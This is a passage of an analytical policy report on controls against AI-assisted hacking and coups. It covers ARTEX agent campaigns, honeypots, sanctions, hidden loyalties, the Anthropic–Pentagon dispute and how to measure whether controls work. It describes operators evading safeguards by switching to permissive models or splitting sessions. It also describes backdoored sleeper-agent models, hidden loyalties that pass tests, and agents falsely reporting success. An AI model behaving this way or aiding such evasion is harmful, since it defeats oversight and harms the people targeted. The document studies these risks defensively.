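| Censys | Machines with an ARTEX console open to the internet | 1,465 |
| Censys | The same, without two blocks of identical machines | about 815 |
| Arete | Addresses that might host ARTEX | about 4,100 |

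Sources disagree about where the FBI got its figure of more than 1,600 exposed consoles. The Vanguard USA repeats a report that it came from Censys, but Shivam's *ARTEX explained* credits Check Point, whose count fits better. These figures count exposed consoles, not attackers. Censys found that 155 of its 1,465 machines, or 10.6%, also ran something else it classes as a threat. Some of the rest may belong to honest testers, and careful attackers keep their consoles off the open internet, so they are not counted.

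In *Chinese AI tool linked to Korean bank hacks halts public updates*, Korea JoongAng Daily judged at the time that the withdrawal was unlikely to prevent further use, and use did continue in the following weeks. The withdrawal ended the original author's improvements, which may have slowed development a little, though other people now maintain the forks and a paid version is on sale. Withdrawing the tool might have helped in the first days, before attackers had noticed it, but after 74 days it was too late.

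Refusals by the model had a more visible effect. Check Point could see the operators' side because the entire databases of ten ARTEX installations were exposed. Three of the ten had American models connected. Check Point saw safeguards intervene only when an operator was using Anthropic's Opus 5.5, and the operator then switched to more permissive Chinese models. The operator lost the difference in ability between the models and probably little else.

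### Hardening the targets

Good basic security works well against an attacker who will accept any victim. AWS's *AI-augmented threat actor accesses FortiGate devices at scale* describes a Russian-speaking criminal who used commercial AI services to get into more than 600 firewalls in over 55 countries between 11 January and 18 February 2026. The attacker got in through management pages that the owners had left open to the internet with weak passwords and no second login step, not through a flaw in the product. According to Amazon's CJ Moses, quoted in CRN's *AI Let 'Unsophisticated' Hacker Breach 600 Fortinet Firewalls*, the attacker abandoned better-defended networks for weaker ones.

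Owners who fixed these problems would have been much safer, but the total number of victims might not have fallen as much. If half of the vulnerable owners had acted, the attacker could have reached the same total by trying twice as many addresses, which takes little effort with AI. The total falls a lot only when weak targets become scarce. According to the March forecast, regional utilities and healthcare providers have long struggled to keep up with basic security, so public money would probably do the most good there.

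A spy service that wants to break into a particular ministry won't move on to another one, so the useful measures are those that take away the access it already has. National Law Review lists CrowdStrike's advice after the Vapor Panda campaign, which includes replacing keys after any suspected leak, even keys that appear only in old backups. Doing this would have made Vapor Panda's old keys to the Greek government body useless.

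Owners also have less time to secure their systems than they used to. AWS measures how long it takes for a newly connected decoy to draw an attempted attack aimed at AI software. Infobae reports that the median fell from 19.5 hours in 2024 to 107 minutes in 2026, and that the fastest attempt in 2026 came after 87 seconds. An engineer who connects a server in the morning and secures it after lunch will often be too late. Nearly half of the attacks on AI software that AWS identified in 2026 used flaws made public the same year. A company that installs updates once a month leaves a newly published flaw open for about 15 days on average.

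Attempts to exploit known flaws in widely used AI software also rose, from about 680,000 in the first quarter of 2026 to 6.2 million in the third. Attempts on the other technologies AWS monitors rose by only about 80%. The attempts were on decoys, so they show what attackers look for but not how often they succeed. Attackers look for AI servers partly because these servers hold cloud credentials and can run a model at the victim's expense.

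Defenders can also use the attackers' tools. After the breach by the stray agent, WorkOS disconnected its internally developed tools from the internet, replaced the credentials they used, and began running ARTEX against its own systems to find what else was exposed.

### Decoys that collected the agents' notes

Amazon runs a worldwide network of decoys called MadPot, which imitate real systems and record what attackers do to them. In 2023, Amazon said the network had tens of thousands of sensors that fed data to its security products and triggered automatic requests for hosting companies to block or remove malicious customers. The network now records about two billion interactions a day, according to Infobae.

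Some of the decoys look like services that provide access to language models. When ARTEX agents sent requests to these decoys, Amazon received the notes that the harness includes with each request. Moses writes that from 3 October to 5 November 2026 the decoys captured agents' operating memory from several campaigns. The agents had presumably found the decoys while looking for models to use for free.

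The largest campaign stole keys to AI models and used them to steal more. According to Cybernews, the agents looked for AI applications exposed to the internet, took their keys, checked that the keys worked and added them to a shared pool. The model requests needed to find more keys were then charged to those in the pool. The operators had told the agents to go through countries in a fixed order, prefer companies' live systems to personal projects, and grade each stolen credential by what it gave access to. They had also ruled out targets in mainland China and government websites. Amazon judges with moderate confidence that the campaigns came from separate groups linked to China.

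Whether such a scheme grows depends on a simple ratio:

new keys per stolen key = inference a key pays for before its owner cuts it off ÷ inference needed to find another working key

Suppose, using invented figures, that a stolen key is good for $500 of inference and finding another costs $100. Each key then pays for finding five more, and the pool of stolen keys grows fivefold every round. If owners set a spending limit of $80, each key yields only 0.8 of a key, and the pool shrinks unless the thieves add their own money. A spending limit therefore protects other customers as well as the one who sets it.

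The notes named hundreds of targets, and Amazon warned the AWS customers who might be affected. It cautions that not every target was breached, which is sensible given the agents' false reports of success. Cybernews adds that Amazon disrupted the campaign on 5 November. Moses gives that date only as the end of the period in which the decoys captured requests, which is weak evidence that the thefts stopped.

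Much of what outsiders know about ARTEX's operators comes from mistakes like these. The ten open databases Check Point found were less than 1% of the live installations it counted. A well-resourced actor that runs its own model never sends its notes to someone else's server, so this type of decoy will mostly catch operators who rely on stolen access. An ordinary decoy, which imitates the victim, can still catch actors that run their own models when they attack it.

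A decoy can also mislead the attacker. Cisco Talos' *It's not personal, it's just business* suggests building decoys for malicious agents to find, then keeping the agents busy. The wasted tokens would cost the attacker little, since reading 100 million of them costs $22 on V4 Flash outside peak hours. False findings could do more harm, because they would stay in the agents' notes and might set the attacker back by days. The FBI's cyber strategy, which CyberScoop quotes, likewise provides for AI tools to "detect, divert, and deceive" attackers.

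Shared warnings reached the public more slowly. Attackers had used ARTEX since at least August, and the FBI's alert came in mid-November. Cybernews points out that the alert summarised 11 earlier reports and described no new incidents. The alert probably still helped organisations that do not follow security companies' publications. Warnings based on a tool's name or files lose value as people rename and alter their copies. An agent's speed is harder to disguise, because an attacker who slows it down gives up one of the main reasons to use agents.

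### Seizures, sanctions and prosecution

Police can disable a tool if it depends on infrastructure they can seize. On 26 August 2026, US authorities announced that they had seized internet domains belonging to QTFY, a Chinese-linked group that sold hacking services. According to ExecutiveGov's *FBI Issues Warning, Seizes Tools Owned by QTFY Hacking Group*, the seizure stopped two of the group's tools from working because the domains were written into them. QTFY's reported customers included China's military and Ministry of State Security, which suggests that a state's operations can depend on one contractor's infrastructure.

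ARTEX has no such central point, because each operator installs a separate copy. Investigators can ask a hosting company to remove one installation, and a model provider can close the account it uses. The operator can then install another copy and connect another model. The operator would mainly lose the accumulated notes, if they were kept only on that server.

A determined contractor can also rebuild. In September 2024 the United States took down a network of more than 200,000 hijacked devices run by Integrity Technology Group, a Chinese company with government contracts. The Treasury imposed sanctions on the company in January 2025. *FBI disrupts Flax Typhoon hacking tools used in global cyberattacks* (Help Net Security, 2026) reports that one of the company's hacking tools was still running in March 2026. *US Seizes 7 Domains Used by China-Linked Hackers to Target Critical Infrastructure*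 (Zhang, 2026) reports that the login page of another was still reachable that September. The FBI seized seven more domains in October 2026, 21 months after the sanctions.

This is a fair guide to how sanctions affect a company whose customers are in its own country, although no AI agents were involved. Sanctions cut the company off from American banks and suppliers, which may raise its costs, but they don't stop its government contracts. Nobody knows how much more the company would have done without them. The Justice Department announced no criminal charges with the October seizures.

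Prosecution works when the suspect is in a country that will cooperate, and even then it takes a long time. In May 2025, South Korea asked Thailand to arrest a Chinese man suspected of leading a hacking ring that had allegedly stolen more than 38 billion won. He arrived in South Korea a year later, according to The Straits Times' *Chinese hacker suspect extradited to South Korea over $32m theft*. The ring had allegedly been hacking for 20 months before the request.

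The ARTEX attacks on South Korean financial institutions will be harder to prosecute. CrowdStrike identified the likely attacker as a 26-year-old man in Guangdong, China. Korea JoongAng Daily reports that the man denies involvement and says somebody stole his identity. China's extradition law bars the government from handing over its own citizens, so even if the South Korean police prove their case, he would probably have to leave China before they could arrest him.

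## When the actor is a government or an AI developer

China's extradition law shields a hacking suspect who, as far as anyone has shown, was working for himself. A government can protect its own operation far more thoroughly, because it may direct the police, write the rules and license the chips. A developer has similar advantages, since it owns the model and stores the logs. Governments and developers run many of the controls described so far.

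| Control | If the operator is a government | If the operator is a developer, or someone who runs one |
|---|---|---|
| Export and cloud rules | It writes them and issues the licences | It already has the chips |
| Classifiers and account bans | It can buy or demand a version without them | It can switch them off |
| Trusted access | It may help decide who is trusted | It approves its own staff |
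| Logs | It can classify them | It decides who reads them |
| Prosecution | It may control the prosecutors | Still possible, if somebody outside finds out |

The middle column applies fully only to governments with a leading developer on their territory, mainly the United States and China. Mali's intelligence service, by contrast, still depended on a foreign company while its interception platform was being built. In the stronger cases, the remaining restraint comes from others, such as judges, legislators, rival companies and employees who refuse to take part.

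### The argument of *AI-Enabled Coups*

Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar, of the research group Forethought, argue in *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025) that AI could weaken this restraint too. Their argument runs as follows:

1. A leader who wants to seize power illegally, or keep it after losing an election, has always needed many people to cooperate, including soldiers, police, officials and engineers.
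2. Some of those people may refuse or leak the plan, and leaders who expect this often don't try.
3. Sufficiently capable AI could do their work.
4. A leader with such AI would no longer need their consent, so a very small group, or even one person, could stage a coup in an established democracy.

Davidson and colleagues think the danger grows if government or military systems are loyal to one person instead of to the law. They think it also grows if a developer's leaders train a hidden loyalty into a model, which would pass its tests and act for them later, or if a few people have exclusive access to the strongest systems for planning, persuasion, hacking and weapons design.

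#### Whether AI removes the people who refuse

South Korea is a recent example of people refusing orders. On 3 December 2024, President Yoon Suk Yeol declared martial law and sent troops to the National Assembly. A special forces commander later testified that Yoon had ordered him to drag the lawmakers out and that he had not obeyed. The lawmakers voted to end martial law, and Yoon lifted it about six hours after declaring it.

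Suppose that a plan needs 20 people, that each has a 10% chance of refusing, and that a single refusal would stop it:

chance that somebody refuses = 1 − (1 − chance of each refusal)^(number of separate decisions)

With 20 people, the chance is 88%. If copies of one AI model did the work of 15 of them, the copies would probably all decide the same way. That would leave six separate decisions, five by people and one by the model, and the chance would fall to 47%. If the model did all the work, the chance would be 10%.

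In practice, soldiers do not decide independently whether to refuse, because they often wait to see what others do. A model might also refuse more reliably than a soldier, although Claude did not keep refusing the user linked to China's police. A leader who controls the model's training can make refusals even rarer, so an analyst should ask who can retrain the model before asking how often it refuses today.

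AI has already replaced some of the people who might object to surveillance. In Mali, one consultant working with Claude replaced engineers, one of whom might have objected to removing the warrant check or told a journalist about it.

The premise is much weaker for physical force. No army can yet occupy a parliament and hold a capital without soldiers, and a robot force large enough to do so would take years to build and would show up in budgets. Davidson and colleagues could reply that a government might replace people gradually and for ordinary reasons, such as saving money or keeping up with a rival. A leader would also need fewer soldiers if surveillance identified protest organisers before the protests began.

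Such a leader would have to trust the AI completely. If the system turned out to have aims of its own, the people who could have stopped it would already be gone. This risk might deter a cautious leader, but it also means an attempted coup could end in loss of control.

#### Hidden loyalties

Developers can hide behaviour in a model. In *Sleeper Agents* (2024), Evan Hubinger and colleagues at Anthropic trained models to write safe code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert flaws when it gave the year as 2024. Standard safety training did not remove the behaviour. A hidden loyalty to a person would be harder to build, because the model would have to recognise for itself when it could help that person without getting caught.

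Auditors can sometimes find an objective hidden in a model. In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), Samuel Marks and colleagues planted one and asked four teams to find it. Three succeeded. The fourth failed; it could only send the model questions, without seeing its weights or training data. Because the researchers planted the objective themselves, the experiment is weak evidence of how well a determined developer could conceal a loyalty, but it does suggest that auditors need more access than a customer has.

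Governments also worry about hidden functions. When the Pentagon excluded Anthropic in March 2026, an official warned in a memorandum that Claude was a black box that might contain backdoors. The Pentagon tests each new Claude model before approving it. It gives the model realistic prompts and compares its answers with human answers and an established baseline. A model with a well-made hidden loyalty could pass these tests, because testers are unlikely to come across the trigger by chance.

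#### Exclusive access to the strongest systems

A developer's staff can use a model before anyone else and without the safeguards that customers face, as AISI did in its December test.

Sceptics can object that several developers have comparable models, so no one stays ahead for long. At AISI's 4.7-month doubling time for task length, a one-month lead would let the leader's models handle cyber tasks only about 16% longer than its rivals' models can (2^(1 ÷ 4.7) = 1.16), which is hardly exclusive access. The lead could grow if AI sped up the leader's research, or if a government merged the leading projects.

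President Trump signed an executive order on 2 June 2026 that lets US officials vet the most advanced AI systems for up to a month before release, if the developers agree, Newsday reports. In September, a coalition letter published by ARI (2026), an American advocacy group, urged Trump to release the framework behind the order and criticised a confidential process that gives the government priority access. Officials have a good reason to test dangerous models early, but while the process is secret, outsiders can't tell whether they use their access only for testing.

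Davidson and colleagues recommend sharing frontier systems with several independent parties and buying AI for critical government systems from more than one supplier. Sharing frontier systems conflicts with trusted access programmes. A compromise would be to keep the systems closed to the public but give access to courts, legislative staff and independent evaluators, who could use them to check the executive.

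### The dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon

Davidson and colleagues also want developers to train models to refuse to help with a coup. A company that does this is deciding which government orders its product will carry out. Anthropic and the Pentagon have spent most of 2026 in court over a less extreme version of that question.

According to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), the Pentagon began using a special version of Claude in March 2025. The terms allowed foreign intelligence analysis and offensive cyber operations but prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. That autumn, the Pentagon demanded the right to use Claude for "all lawful uses". Anthropic agreed to drop most of its restrictions but kept those two prohibitions.

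On 24 February 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth gave Anthropic three days to accept his terms. He threatened either to exclude the company as a supply-chain risk or to invoke the Defense Production Act and compel it to supply Claude without restrictions. He was thus threatening to treat Anthropic as either a danger to national security or essential to it. Anthropic refused, and on 27 February President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using its products.

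Hegseth accused Anthropic of seeking veto power over military operations. The democratic case for his position is strong, because voters can replace a president and Congress can change the law, but neither can dismiss a company's chief executive. A commander also needs to know that equipment will work during an operation. According to a Pentagon official, Anthropic had said at a December 2025 meeting that the military would have to call the company in real time to request an exception to either limit.

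Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, accepted that the Pentagon makes military decisions and offered to help it move to another supplier. He argued that Claude was not reliable enough for lethal autonomous warfare, where a mistake could be grave, and that existing law was not written for the surveillance AI makes possible. His argument about surveillance resembles the first premise of *AI-Enabled Coups*. An agency may lawfully hold scattered records on millions of people but be unable to monitor them because it lacks the staff to read everything, and AI agents remove that limit without any change in the law.

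A rule that permits all lawful uses works only if someone independent decides what is lawful. The executive branch usually makes that judgement first, and courts may never review a secret programme. Limits set by the developer avoid this problem but give power to unelected company executives, who might themselves be planning to misuse the model. Anyone worried about coups therefore has reason to distrust complete control by either the government or the developer.

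Anthropic's two limits were weak as a practical control because the company cannot see the Pentagon's prompts, or change or shut down a model once it is deployed there. The Pentagon could also use other suppliers. Hegseth told Anthropic that other suppliers had never raised such concerns, and OpenAI announced its own deal within hours of the break. A supplier's refusal can deny a government one model and draw public attention to the disputed use, but preventing that use would require every capable supplier to refuse.

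#### Two courts, two laws

The Pentagon excluded Anthropic under two laws, and the company challenged each exclusion in a different court. National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds the Anthropic Ban* explains why the courts reached different results.

| | California district court, 27 August 2026 | D.C. Circuit appeals court, 25 September 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Law | 10 U.S.C. § 3252 | 41 U.S.C. § 4713 |
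| Whose conduct can create the risk | An adversary's | Any person's |
| Whether the supplier needs a bad motive | Yes | No |
| Retaliation for Anthropic's speech | Proved | Not proved; the cause was a contract dispute |
| Right to a hearing before exclusion | Violated | A hearing afterwards was enough |
| Result | Exclusion unlawful | Exclusion upheld, 2–1 |

The two rulings are compatible on what the laws mean, because Congress wrote the second law more broadly. It covers anyone who may "manipulate" a product's design or operation. ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026) quotes the majority's view that the test is "what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it". The courts disagree about retaliation. The California judge noted that the government had kept negotiating with Anthropic after calling it a threat, and was still discussing work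 with its Mythos model. She concluded that officials wanted to make an example of a critic. The appeals majority pointed out that the Pentagon had done business with Anthropic for years while the company advocated for AI safety.

The appeals ruling matters beyond this contract because the majority counted Anthropic's training of Claude to decline certain tasks as manipulation. A developer may still train a model to refuse unlawful orders, as Davidson and colleagues recommend, but under the majority's reading, the Pentagon could exclude the model because of that training. Judge Karen Henderson, who dissented, warned that the government could now designate any contractor that enforces restrictions officials dislike, even lawful ones applied in good faith.

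Anthropic asked the full appeals court on 13 October to rehear the case. *Anthropic seeks D.C. Circuit rehearing on supply chain label* (The Vanguard USA) summarises the company's argument that the majority turned a law against hostile foreign actors into one that reaches every government contractor. The government opposed the request on 18 November (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, expects the full court to take the case because it has reversed three major rulings that favoured the executive since 2018. The request was still pending in late November. In the meantime, the Pentagon can keep Claude out of its systems and its contractors' work for it, but the appeals ruling does not bar other agencies from using the model.

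### Checks inside the developer

Most rules for AI companies take effect when a model goes on sale, which is too late to prevent misuse by insiders. California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act is an exception. It requires large developers to explain publicly how they manage catastrophic risks from using frontier models internally, and to regularly send the state's emergency services office a summary of their assessments. But the Act defines catastrophic risk by deaths, injuries and property damage, so a hidden loyalty that had not yet hurt anyone might not qualify. The Act also exempts lawful activity of the federal government.

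A stricter rule for internal use would treat employees more like customers. Nobody, including the chief executive, could run an unreleased model with its safeguards off unless a second person approved the purpose, and the system would record the session in a log that neither of them could edit. Researchers need unrestricted models to test for dangers, so the rule would have to allow this work but limit how many people do it.

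Separation of duties applies the same idea to training. The person who writes a change to a model should not also approve it or check the result. In May 2025, Grok, the chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI, began to bring up claims of "white genocide" in South Africa in unrelated conversations. xAI found that somebody had altered Grok's instructions without authorisation, and said that the change had bypassed its review process. Users noticed almost immediately because the result was so crude. A loyalty carefully trained into a model would be much harder for them to notice. Separation of duties fails if the reviewers all answer to the person they are meant to check.

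#### Auditors under the White House accord

On 29 September 2026, Trump and the heads of six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence ("super intelligence" is the administration's term for AI). Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* describes its four layers: internal controls on models during training and deployment, an internal team that tests those controls, an external auditor or evaluator, and an independent board committee that receives reports from the other three.

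Reuters' *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* reports that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX agreed on 3 December to form the internal team and hire the auditor by the end of the year. They also committed to minimum standards for internal controls by 31 January 2027, and aim to have the board committees meet by then.

The accord's first layer covers models in training, so it reaches unreleased systems that most laws miss. But it is voluntary, and Trump called it morally binding. Business Standard's *US AI accord* notes that the accord establishes no common auditor or single testing method, so one company's auditor might examine the weights and training data while another's sees only test results. The accord lists cyber, biological and chemical threats as risks, along with models that break into systems unexpectedly. It does not list misuse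 by a company's own leaders, though an auditor could look for hidden loyalties when checking alignment.

The auditor also works for the company it examines and reports to its board. Financial auditors have the same conflict of interest, but they follow common standards and can lose their licences. The accord would be a better check on a rogue employee than on a chief executive with a friendly board. It offers almost no protection against a government, which could have the developer's full cooperation.

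#### Employees who report misuse

Employees may be the only people who know about a secret project, so protecting them helps preserve the possibility of refusal that Davidson and colleagues fear losing. California's Act bars developers from retaliating against employees responsible for assessing or managing serious safety risks if they report a catastrophic danger or a violation of the Act. It also requires large developers to provide an anonymous internal reporting channel. An engineer in another department who saw a suspicious training run might have to rely on general whistleblower law.

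Whistleblowing also becomes less useful as AI does more of the work. If three people and a thousand agents build a system that would otherwise take 50 people, there are three potential whistleblowers instead of 50, unless the agents can report too. Letting a model contact outsiders would be risky, because it might misunderstand an innocent project or leak secrets. It would be safer for the model to report concerns to an internal office that the project's leaders do not control.

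### Checks inside the government

In a government, another branch plays the role of an outside auditor. The Pentagon's version of Claude already records a risk score for each prompt, but Anthropic has no access to the scores. The system could send them automatically to the department's inspector general and to the congressional committees that oversee it. Because a president can dismiss an inspector general, the committees would be the safer recipient, provided that members of the minority party could read the scores. Every extra reader makes a leak more likely, which is a serious drawback for real intelligence operations. Sampling a small share of the records, or encrypting them until both branches agreed to open them, would reduce that risk but might delay a warning until it was too late.

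The March 2026 forecast of autonomous hackers recommends that governments require executive-level authorisation and a documented risk assessment for high-risk offensive operations. This would stop an overeager unit from starting a crisis. If the executive is the threat, however, the requirement only creates a record, which investigators may later find useful.

#### Directive 3000.09

The main American policy on autonomous weapons is the Pentagon's Directive 3000.09. The version issued in January 2023 allows them but requires designs that let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". Senior officials must review most new systems before development and again before deployment, though the deputy secretary of defense can waive these reviews when there is an urgent military need. The directive is the Pentagon's own policy, so its leaders can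 change it without a vote in Congress.

Human approval protects against some actors better than others. Happe, Cito and Wachter (2026), in *The Ethics of Autonomous AI Agents for Offensive Security*, point out that it helps a well-meaning operator avoid accidents but does not stop a malicious one, who can approve the attack. That is true of a criminal working alone, but in an army the person who approves a strike is usually not the person who wants a coup, so each required approval keeps one more person involved who might refuse. This benefit disappears if one officer approves hundreds of strikes an hour without time to examine them.

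### The UN talks on autonomous weapons

In principle, international law could restrain a government that has escaped its domestic checks. News' *Why is the world struggling to regulate ‘killer robots’?* (2026) explains that humanitarian law already applies to autonomous weapons, which select and attack targets without a person approving each strike. Their users must distinguish civilians from combatants, avoid disproportionate harm and take feasible precautions. But states have not agreed on a treaty with specific prohibitions.

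On 21 November 2026, the Seventh Review Conference of the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons in Geneva agreed only to develop an instrument on autonomous weapons within two years. *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (News, 2026) reports that a group of government experts will also recommend whether the instrument should be legally binding. The UN secretary-general had wanted a binding treaty concluded by the end of 2026. The Red Cross regretted the missed opportunity and repeated its call to prohibit autonomous weapons that are unpredictable or target people, and to restrict the rest.

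According to Khaama Press' *UN Talks on Killer Robots End Without Binding Agreement*, about 100 countries supported adopting binding rules soon, while the United States, Russia and Israel opposed the plan. The convention has 128 parties and decides by consensus, so any one party can block a treaty. Supporters could negotiate elsewhere, as states did for the 1997 ban on anti-personnel landmines. That treaty has more than 150 parties, but the United States, Russia and China never joined. The states most able to build autonomous weapons might also stay out of a new treaty.

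Even a binding protocol to the convention would do little about coups. The convention covers wars between states and armed conflicts within them, but expressly excludes riots and other internal disturbances. The protocol might therefore not apply to a government that used autonomous weapons to clear protesters from its own capital, and any limits would have to come from human rights law and the country's constitution.

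## Testing a set of controls against three actors

A government that controls its own police, courts and chips is the hardest actor to constrain. Most operators are weaker, and they differ in which controls they can ignore. The three actors below are invented, though each resembles real cases. This section assumes that governments and companies enforce every control as designed, including those that are still bills or proposals. This favours the controls, so a control that fails here would probably do worse in practice.

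### Three operators, step by step

A state intelligence service runs an OC4 operation with 100 people, a year and $10 million. It wants to read the mail of a foreign ministry and two drone manufacturers without anyone noticing. Its own hackers could get into all three without AI, so AI mainly helps it go after 200 more organisations at the same time. The service owns 24 H100s, just enough to hold V4 Pro, and these could finish the planning for 200 intrusions in about 33 days. The agents keep their notes on the same machines and need only a command line to act. The service never sends a request to an AI developer.

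A defence contractor has 30 staff, $1 million and six months to deliver software that plans drone missions for its country's air force. Its engineers could write it without AI in about a year, so the contractor wants AI to speed up the work. The leading American developers do not serve its country, so it buys access to a closed model from a reseller relay. If it uses 20 billion tokens at $5 per million, it pays $100,000. It keeps the code and notes on its own servers, and the air force already has the drones.

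A criminal group has six people and $50,000. It steals companies' data and demands money not to publish it, and it has no preference about which companies it targets. Without AI, it could handle a few victims a month. It runs its agents on stolen keys and stores their notes on a rented server. Unlike the other two actors, it needs accounts at cryptocurrency exchanges to turn ransoms into cash.

The analyst then has to work out what each actor would do after losing its main route to a model. The state service already runs its own model, so it would lose nothing. The contractor could host V4 Flash or V4 Pro for six months at a cost of $105,000 to $315,000. The criminals could pay DeepSeek about $308 to plan each intrusion, and their savings would cover planning for about 160 intrusions.

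In the table, a control "binds" if it forces the actor to give up its aim or settle for much less, and "misses" if the actor would hardly notice it.

| Control | State service | Contractor | Criminal group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chip export, rental and location rules | Misses: it has its chips | Adds cost, if it needs its own servers | Misses |
| Training thresholds | Misses | Misses | Misses |
| Identity and region checks | Misses | Adds cost: the relay has to replace accounts | Misses: the key's owner is a real customer |
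| Request classifiers | Misses | Adds delay: it has to disguise military work | Adds delay: it switches to a weaker, more permissive model |
| Retention and account review | Misses | Adds delay when the relay loses accounts | Adds delay when it loses keys |
| Trusted access | Adds delay: it waits for open-weight models to catch up | Misses: it needs ordinary programming | Adds delay, as for the state |
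| Weight security | Adds cost, if it wants the newest model | Misses | Misses |
| Withholding new open weights | Adds delay | Adds delay to its fallback | Adds delay |
| Agent identifiers | Misses | Misses | Misses |
| Spending limits on keys | Misses | Adds cost, if the relay uses stolen keys | Adds cost: about $308 per intrusion |
| Checks by banks and exchanges | Misses | Misses: the air force pays it | May bind: it needs to cash out |
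| Updates and replaced keys at the target | Adds delay, and binds at some targets | Misses: it has no target to break into | Adds cost: it looks for weaker victims |
| Detection inside the target's network | Binds once the victim notices | Misses | Adds delay |
| Sanctions and prosecution | Misses | Adds cost, if it buys foreign parts | Binds in countries that cooperate |

The only controls that constrain the state service are those the victim applies. The service needs secrecy, so a ministry that notices the intrusion can end it by replacing its keys, even without knowing who was responsible.

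No single control stops the contractor, but delays matter to a company with a deadline. If the relay loses its accounts after every two weeks of use and needs three days to replace them, the contractor is without the model 18% of the time, or about 32 days out of six months. Anthropic has also launched classifiers meant to catch more weapons work. The contractor might respond by moving early to V4 Pro, a weaker model.

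The entry for exchanges is the least certain, since the group needs only one exchange to accept it. Other entries depend on the actor's aim. A contractor doing research on dangerous viruses would need abilities that developers reserve for vetted users, so trusted access would hinder it far more than anything in the table does.

### What layers and delays are worth

A common defence of imperfect controls is that several together are strong. Suppose that an intruder has to get past a developer's identity check, its request classifier and the victim's own defences, and that each stops 70% of attempts:

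share getting through = 0.3 × 0.3 × 0.3 = 2.7%

An operator with a stolen key avoids the identity check, so 9% of its attempts get through (0.3 × 0.3). An operator using an open-weight model also avoids the developer's classifier, so 30% get through. Open-weight models have some built-in safeguards, but *Beyond the Binary* (2026), a report on governing such models, points out that users can bypass them through further training or cleverly written prompts.

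The protection weakens long before everyone switches to open weights. If one attempt in ten uses open weights and the other nine still face all three layers, 5.4% of attempts get through, twice the previous rate.

The 70% is invented, and the 2.7% also assumes that the layers are independent, meaning that an attempt that gets past one is no more likely to get past the next. Skilled operators probably do better against every layer. In the extreme case, where the same 30% of attempts beat every layer, three layers are no better than one. The calculation also assumes that each operator tries only once. With 50 tries against three layers, an operator has a 75% chance of getting through at least once (1 − 0.973⁵⁰). With five tries against one layer, the chance is 83% (1 − 0.7⁵).

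Other controls leave a route open but make it more expensive. On Epoch AI's estimate that the cost of a given ability falls 13-fold a year, the time until falling prices cancel the increase is:

months = 12 × log(factor by which the control raises the cost) ÷ log(13)

Controls that raise the cost twofold, tenfold and a hundredfold are offset in about 3, 11 and 22 months, respectively.

A tenfold increase would raise the contractor's bill to $1 million, its whole budget. The cost of the same work would fall back to $100,000 eleven months later, but the contract would have ended by then. The contractor would not pay the higher price, because it could host V4 Pro for at most $315,000. As long as an open-weight model is good enough for the job, its cost limits how much a control on closed models can add to the bill.

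The delay formula assumes that the price trend continues and holds for the ability the operator needs. It also assumes that the control multiplies the price of tokens, but a fixed charge, such as the cost of a forged document for each account, does not shrink as tokens get cheaper. Finally, it assumes the targets stay as they are, although their owners may be using cheaper models too.

A control can still be useful after the cost it adds for an operator has been offset. If it keeps the price ten times as high as it would otherwise be, the operator stays about eleven months behind for as long as the control lasts.

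### How to tell whether a control works

Developers often publish how many accounts they banned or requests they refused. These figures describe the developer's effort, but an analyst needs to know what the operators did next. Anthropic describes an Iranian operator who used free accounts spread over 16 one-person organisations to build surveillance tools. Claude refused nine out of ten openly malicious requests, but the safeguards worked less consistently once the operator split the work into smaller sessions, and the operator still built a program that recorded people's keystrokes. The refusal rate alone would have overstated how well the safeguards worked.

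#### Time until a banned operator returns

The covert platform that served life scientists returned within days of being banned. A developer could publish the median time to return for all its bans, but it should count operators it has not seen again as unknown, because some will have given up while others will have found a better disguise or gone to a competitor. Anthropic found a Kenyan operator producing fake grassroots tweets in batches of 50 after OpenAI told it about a repeat offender on OpenAI's service. Developers therefore have to share information to measure returns properly. The experts Gekker and colleagues consulted ranked sharing incident reports sixth among AI security priorities for cost-effectiveness.

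#### The price of illicit access

If controls made access scarce, illicit access would cost more than a legitimate subscription. Jet Night's unlimited plan costs about $60 a month, which is 24% to 60% of the legitimate price. The discount partly reflects the risk of losing access or getting a different model from the one advertised, so investigators would have to buy access and test what they received. They should also track the ratio of the two prices rather than just the illicit price, which will fall as AI gets cheaper.

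#### Movement to weaker models

Operators lose capability when they switch to a weaker model, as the bird-flu researcher did when Anthropic's classifiers left only two of the company's weakest models usable. Investigators can estimate the loss by comparing both models on the same harmless tasks. The number of blocked requests is a poor measure of it. The covert platform's developer wrote a test to check that prompts Claude would normally reject went to a more permissive model instead. Once such a system works, fewer requests are blocked, and an AI developer could mistake this for a decline in misuse.

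#### The share of attempts seen

This is the hardest of the four to measure, because nobody has a list of the attempts that everyone missed. Ecologists have a similar problem when they count fish in a lake, and their method needs two independent observers:

estimated total = (cases A found × cases B found) ÷ cases both found

Suppose an AI developer finds 40 hacking campaigns in a year, a security company finds 30, and six are on both lists. The developer found six of the security company's 30, or 20%, so its 40 are probably about 20% of all campaigns, which puts the total at about 200. Together they found 64 campaigns, or 32% of that total. The true total is probably higher, because careless operators are likely to appear on both lists and careful ones on neither.

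A developer can also hire testers to run harmless imitations of a campaign through relays and count how many its staff notice. If the staff notice five out of 20, the detection rate is about 25% for operators who behave like the testers.

### Why companies' reports undercount misuse

A company can report only the operations that use its models and that it detects:

reported cases = all operations × share using the company's models × share detected

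Suppose there are 1,000 misuse operations in a year, and 40% of them use one company's models. The company detects a quarter of those and reports 100 cases. The next year there are 1,500 operations, but stronger safeguards have driven most operators elsewhere, so only 10% use the company's models. The company now detects 40% of those operations and reports 60 cases. Reported misuse has fallen by 40% even though actual misuse has risen by half.

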